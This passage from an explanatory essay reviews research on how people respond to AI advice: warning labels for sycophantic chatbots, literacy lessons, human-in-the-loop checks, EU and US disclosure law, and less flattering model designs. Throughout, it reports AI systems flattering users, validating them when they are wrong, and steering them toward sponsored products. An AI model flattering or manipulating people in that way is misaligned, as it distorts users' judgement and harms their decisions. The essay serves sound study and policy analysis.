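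The case for using similar tactics is that honest warnings may fail, since even recognising a model's political bias did little to protect people from it. If a mocking nickname made users wary when a factual warning did not, it could prevent real harm. It might also offset the machine heuristic, which can make people trust a manipulative system too much. Some would add that a company that manipulates its users has no right to complain, but the nickname manipulates the public, who have done nothing to deserve it.

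The main practical objection is that a nickname doesn't help people tell bad advice from good. Suppose a shopping assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 good and 100 harmful, and people accept 80% of each kind. This example compares a nickname that makes people a quarter less likely to accept any recommendation with a warning that describes what harmful ones look like.

| | Harmful recommendations accepted | Good recommendations accepted |
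|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 80 | 720 |
| Nickname | 60 | 540 |
| Specific warning | 40 | 702 |

The nickname stops people from accepting 20 harmful recommendations but also leads them to reject 180 good ones. It is worthwhile only if accepting a harmful recommendation does more than nine times as much damage as rejecting a good one. If half the recommendations were harmful, the nickname would break even when the two errors did equal damage. The nickname could also make people distrust other systems, as in the research on spillover, and any good recommendations they rejected as a result would add to the harm.

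Someone who believes a system could cause a catastrophe will say the harm is far more than nine times greater. If they are right, the calculation supports them. But a person who believes that refusing medical AI leads to thousands of deaths can use the same reasoning to justify manipulating people into accepting it. If both do so, the public has no good way to find out which is right. Evidence that the system is dangerous is also a relevant reason to refuse it, so an opponent with such evidence can present it openly.

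Exploiting bias is therefore easiest to excuse when a system gives hardly any good advice and honest warnings have already failed. The Reddit experiment does not seem to have met the second condition, since it ended after an ethical backlash.

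## What protects judgement and what does not

A measure protects judgement only if it leads people to follow good AI decisions more often than bad ones. Many measures only make people either more or less willing to accept whatever a system recommends.

Suppose a program makes 100 decisions, 80 good and 20 bad, and a clerk accepts three-quarters of each kind. In the table, an outcome is right when the clerk accepts a good decision or rejects a bad one.

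| | Good decisions accepted (of 80) | Bad decisions accepted (of 20) | Right outcomes (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 60 | 15 | 65 |
| Reassuring notice | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Alarming notice | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Measure that makes errors easier to spot | 69 | 6 | 83 |

Neither notice helps the clerk tell good decisions from bad ones, so the reassuring notice improves outcomes only because this program is usually right. If 80 of the 100 decisions were bad, the same notice would reduce the number of right outcomes from 35 to 26, and the alarming one would raise it to 50.

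The last measure does, yet the clerk still accepts 75 decisions in total, so a researcher who recorded only that total would conclude that the measure had no effect. A proper test therefore needs both good and bad advice, with a separate acceptance rate for each.

### Warning people about flattery

Cheng and colleagues found that one conversation with a flattering chatbot left people more certain they were right. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested an obvious remedy: warning people. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns of live chat with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and varied only the banner above the chat.

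The first group saw no banner, and the second read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth read the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. The table gives each group's difference from the group with no banner, in *d*. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

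| | Plain AI notice | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Under 0.08 either way* | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way* | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | Under 0.08 either way* | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning to it | Under 0.08 either way* | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05* | −0.08* | −0.09* |
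| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03* | +0.06* | −0.01* |

The plain notice had no measurable effect. The two warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence on how they saw their own behaviour.

The warnings could still have a small benefit. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two warnings' effects on people's belief that they were right reach −0.19 and −0.20. Even an effect of that size would undo only part of the harm. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, flattery raised this belief by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation of people's answers was about 1.5 points, an effect of −0.20 would reverse 0.3 points of that increase.

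All participants talked to a flattering model, so the experiment cannot show whether the warnings lowered trust to the level people would have in a candid chatbot. It also cannot show whether warnings help people tell deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. Some participants had presumably behaved well, but a warning that made everyone doubt themselves would still have looked successful.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Flattery may work through feelings, such as feeling understood, while a warning only changes people's considered opinion of the chatbot. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Finally, a warning may give people a false sense that they understand the system, which can make them rely on it more.

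People felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them, which fits the first explanation, but the experiment did not directly test any of the three. The wording may also have been too vague to act on. "May agree" leaves open how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong, which users need to know to decide how much weight to give its agreement. A banner stating that this chatbot sides with every user, whatever they did, would be a stronger test.

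### Making people less averse

Other measures aim to make people accept algorithms more. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23, about the size of the average aversion in the Zehnle meta-analysis (−0.21). Changing the setting in which people interact with the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55.

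Capogrosso and colleagues recommend that future research try telling people how many others found an algorithm useful, or presenting the task as more objective. Either could raise acceptance of a bad algorithm as easily as a good one, because popularity is only weak evidence of an algorithm's quality and the way a task is described is not evidence of it.

Letting people adjust an algorithm's output might protect judgement better, because they could correct its mistakes. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict American pupils' maths results from short profiles. Participants chose between estimates from a statistical model and from another person, knowing that both missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. When they had to submit the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust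 it, that share rose by 7 percentage points.

The adjustments made predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles when people could make changes and 17.4 when they could not. People were also more confident in the predictions they could change, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

Participants changed 64% of the more accurate estimates but only 60% of the least accurate quarter, and their changes to that quarter were smaller, although those estimates needed the most correction. They may have had little chance of doing better, because they saw the same facts as the model and never learned the true results. A doctor who has examined the patient knows things that a program does not, so her corrections might be more useful.

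Inviting users to give feedback to a system has less predictable effects. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), 107 people reviewed 90 images from a simulated face detector that was right 80% of the time. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around faces. Those who made corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse, perhaps because correcting the errors made those errors memorable.

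Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that giving feedback on such objective tasks lowers trust, but the difference in trust in this experiment could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that people misjudged the system. On average they thought its accuracy fell over three rounds, when it stayed the same. In later experiments, where people judged which words revealed a text's subject, they thought accuracy rose, though again it had not changed.

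### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see a program's answer first may use it as a starting point and adjust too little, so some researchers have them make their own judgement before seeing it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tried this with simulated criminal cases. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three cases and judged whether each defendant was guilty. A supposed AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when people saw them before judging.

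The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, a program that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating first and then confirm or change it. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first seems to cover prisoners at every risk level. Officials do not see the 18% figure when they use the program, so they have little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

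A safeguard against wrong advice should still let people accept correct advice, but people who have already committed to an answer might cling to it. Two other results suggest that the benefit of answering first can outweigh this drawback. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the program's and then predicted again. The Hungarian students who diagnosed X-rays before seeing an AI's answer then corrected about three times as many mistakes as they introduced.

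People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still over-rely on it. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals, deciding first made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but some still did. Deciding first also takes time, and it helps little when a person cannot judge the case at all.

Giving people sources to check may also help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. Sources are not a sure remedy, however. In the fact-checking research described earlier, retrieved evidence left people overconfident in some of their wrong judgements.

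### Lessons about AI and statistics

Short lessons have produced conflicting results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave Estonian students in their final year of school either a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use, or only a brief introduction. The students then decided whether to use ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles. Half of the answers were wrong.

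| | Brief introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Gap | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

The lesson made students more sceptical, but mostly towards right answers. The drop in right answers accepted was probably not due to chance, but the drop in wrong answers accepted could have been. With only 36 students, all these figures are rough. The researchers also excluded five students for reading the lesson in under 30 seconds. That rule applied only to the lesson group, so the two groups may have differed in how carefully they worked.

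Puppart and Aru cite earlier texts that did better. One by Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data, and a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru also cite research in which reminders to verify an AI's output reduced both. Warning people about where a system fails, or telling them to check its output, gives them more to act on than a general description of its faults.

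Practice may protect judgement better than reading does. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in which French pupils aged 13 to 15 tried out prompts, evaluated a chatbot's replies and decided whether to continue. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts, some of which were too vague to produce a good answer.

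After using a vague prompt, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers were modestly better. This comes closer to the standard than the Estonian result because the pupils became more discerning, not just more suspicious.

However, Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The final sample had 116 pupils. They did not check whether the benefit lasted beyond two days.

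Knowing about AI can also make people too sure of themselves. Aalto University reports research in which everyone tended to overestimate how well they had done with ChatGPT's help, and people with higher AI literacy were more overconfident.

The broadest evidence on statistical literacy comes from *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a study of 1,921 people in 20 countries. Participants answered 14 questions on basic statistics and rated, from 0 to 5, how likely they were to trust or recommend algorithms in 12 imaginary situations. Half the situations were low-stakes, such as choosing a restaurant, and half were high-stakes, such as hiring or court decisions.

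When the scenario described the algorithm's method, the statistical model's estimate for someone who got every statistical literacy question right was about 0.6 points lower than for someone who got none right in high-stakes situations, and about 0.6 points higher in low-stakes ones. The researchers interpret this as critical evaluation. Being more careful when a mistake would do more harm is sensible, but the scenarios contained no right or wrong advice, so the results cannot show whether statistically literate people recognise errors better. The researchers also measured literacy without teaching it, and people who know statistics may differ from others in many ways.

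### What the law requires

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's aim or only its effect.

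The harm requirement leaves out a good deal of manipulation. The chatbot that steered readers towards sponsored books would probably escape the ban, because the readers were about as willing to keep their books as anyone else, but the ban might cover an assistant that steered people towards ruinous loans. Flattery that a model learned from users' ratings is harder to classify, because perhaps nobody chose it as a technique.

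Other rules require disclosure:

- Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
- California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it human. Users known to be minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours.
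- New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours as it continues. It applies whether or not the user is likely to be misled.

In the warning-label experiment, a plain notice of this kind had no measurable effect. But participants in every group probably assumed that they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the notice. The result is therefore stronger evidence against New York's repeated reminders than against California's rule for users who would otherwise be misled. People who mistake a chatbot for a person may respond differently once they learn it is an AI, as participants did in the research on empathy. They also have an interest in not being deceived about what they are talking to, even if the truth would not change their decision.

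Neither state's law requires companies to warn users about flattery, and the experiment gives little reason to think such a warning would help much. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a New York Senate bill, S9051B, whose stated aim is instead to stop AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

The AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and overseers must be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Appointing an overseer is not enough, because in the Zurich experiment people with full power to change an estimate were least likely to change the worst ones. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which gives companies time to test their oversight. A company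 could have overseers record their own judgement before they see the system's, and plant known errors to measure how many they catch.

### Changing the model

A developer could also make the model itself less flattering. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested several ways for a chatbot to respond to a user's guess. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, people guessed the rule and GPT-5.1 gave them more examples.

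| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sequences that followed the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| With instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% |

Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns little from 8-10-12, because it fits both that guess and the true rule. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that when perfectly rational users treat such examples as independent evidence, each user becomes surer of their own guess, but the average belief in each possible rule across all users does not change.

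More people dropped out when the examples were random, and 16.1% gave no final confidence rating. Even if all of them had failed to find the rule, the success rate would have been about 25%, four times the rate for the ordinary chatbot. Contradicting people was not clearly better than confirming their guesses. The best remedy for flattery may therefore be evidence that does not depend on what the user already thinks, rather than automatic disagreement.

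The experiment had no group working without a chatbot, so it does not show that the ordinary chatbot made people do worse than they would have alone. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included such a group and found that an ordinary, fairly sycophantic chatbot helped. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting share prices. They indicated which way they were leaning, then decided with or without first chatting with an AI.

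The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that they would move further apart. Accuracy also rose by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer. On a question such as how much to give away, agreement does not prove good judgement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people get useful information from the chatbot's advice and allow for the flattery they expect.

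The benefit still depended on how the chatbot behaved. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, most of the benefit disappeared, and choices were not significantly closer together than without AI. It is a reasonable guess that a less sycophantic version would help more than the ordinary chatbot did, but the researchers did not test one.

Companies have little reason to add flattery, because people found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But they also have little reason to remove it, since Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a flattering model to a critical one. A chatbot might avoid choosing between praise and criticism by asking questions. MIT News quotes a report on research in which AI that gave direct answers was more likely to foster reliance, while AI that asked questions was better at getting people to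 learn.

Changing the model reaches people who ignore warning banners or think that flattery affects only others. However, it usually depends on the developer, whereas a regulator or an employer can require a warning on a system it did not build. A model that opposed everyone would fail the standard, as would a warning that made everyone doubtful. An experiment could compare the two approaches by having independent judges decide who was in the right in each conflict, then assigning people to a flattering or a candid model, with or without a warning. The better protection would be the one that made people who had behaved badly more willing to apologise without making the others doubt themselves.
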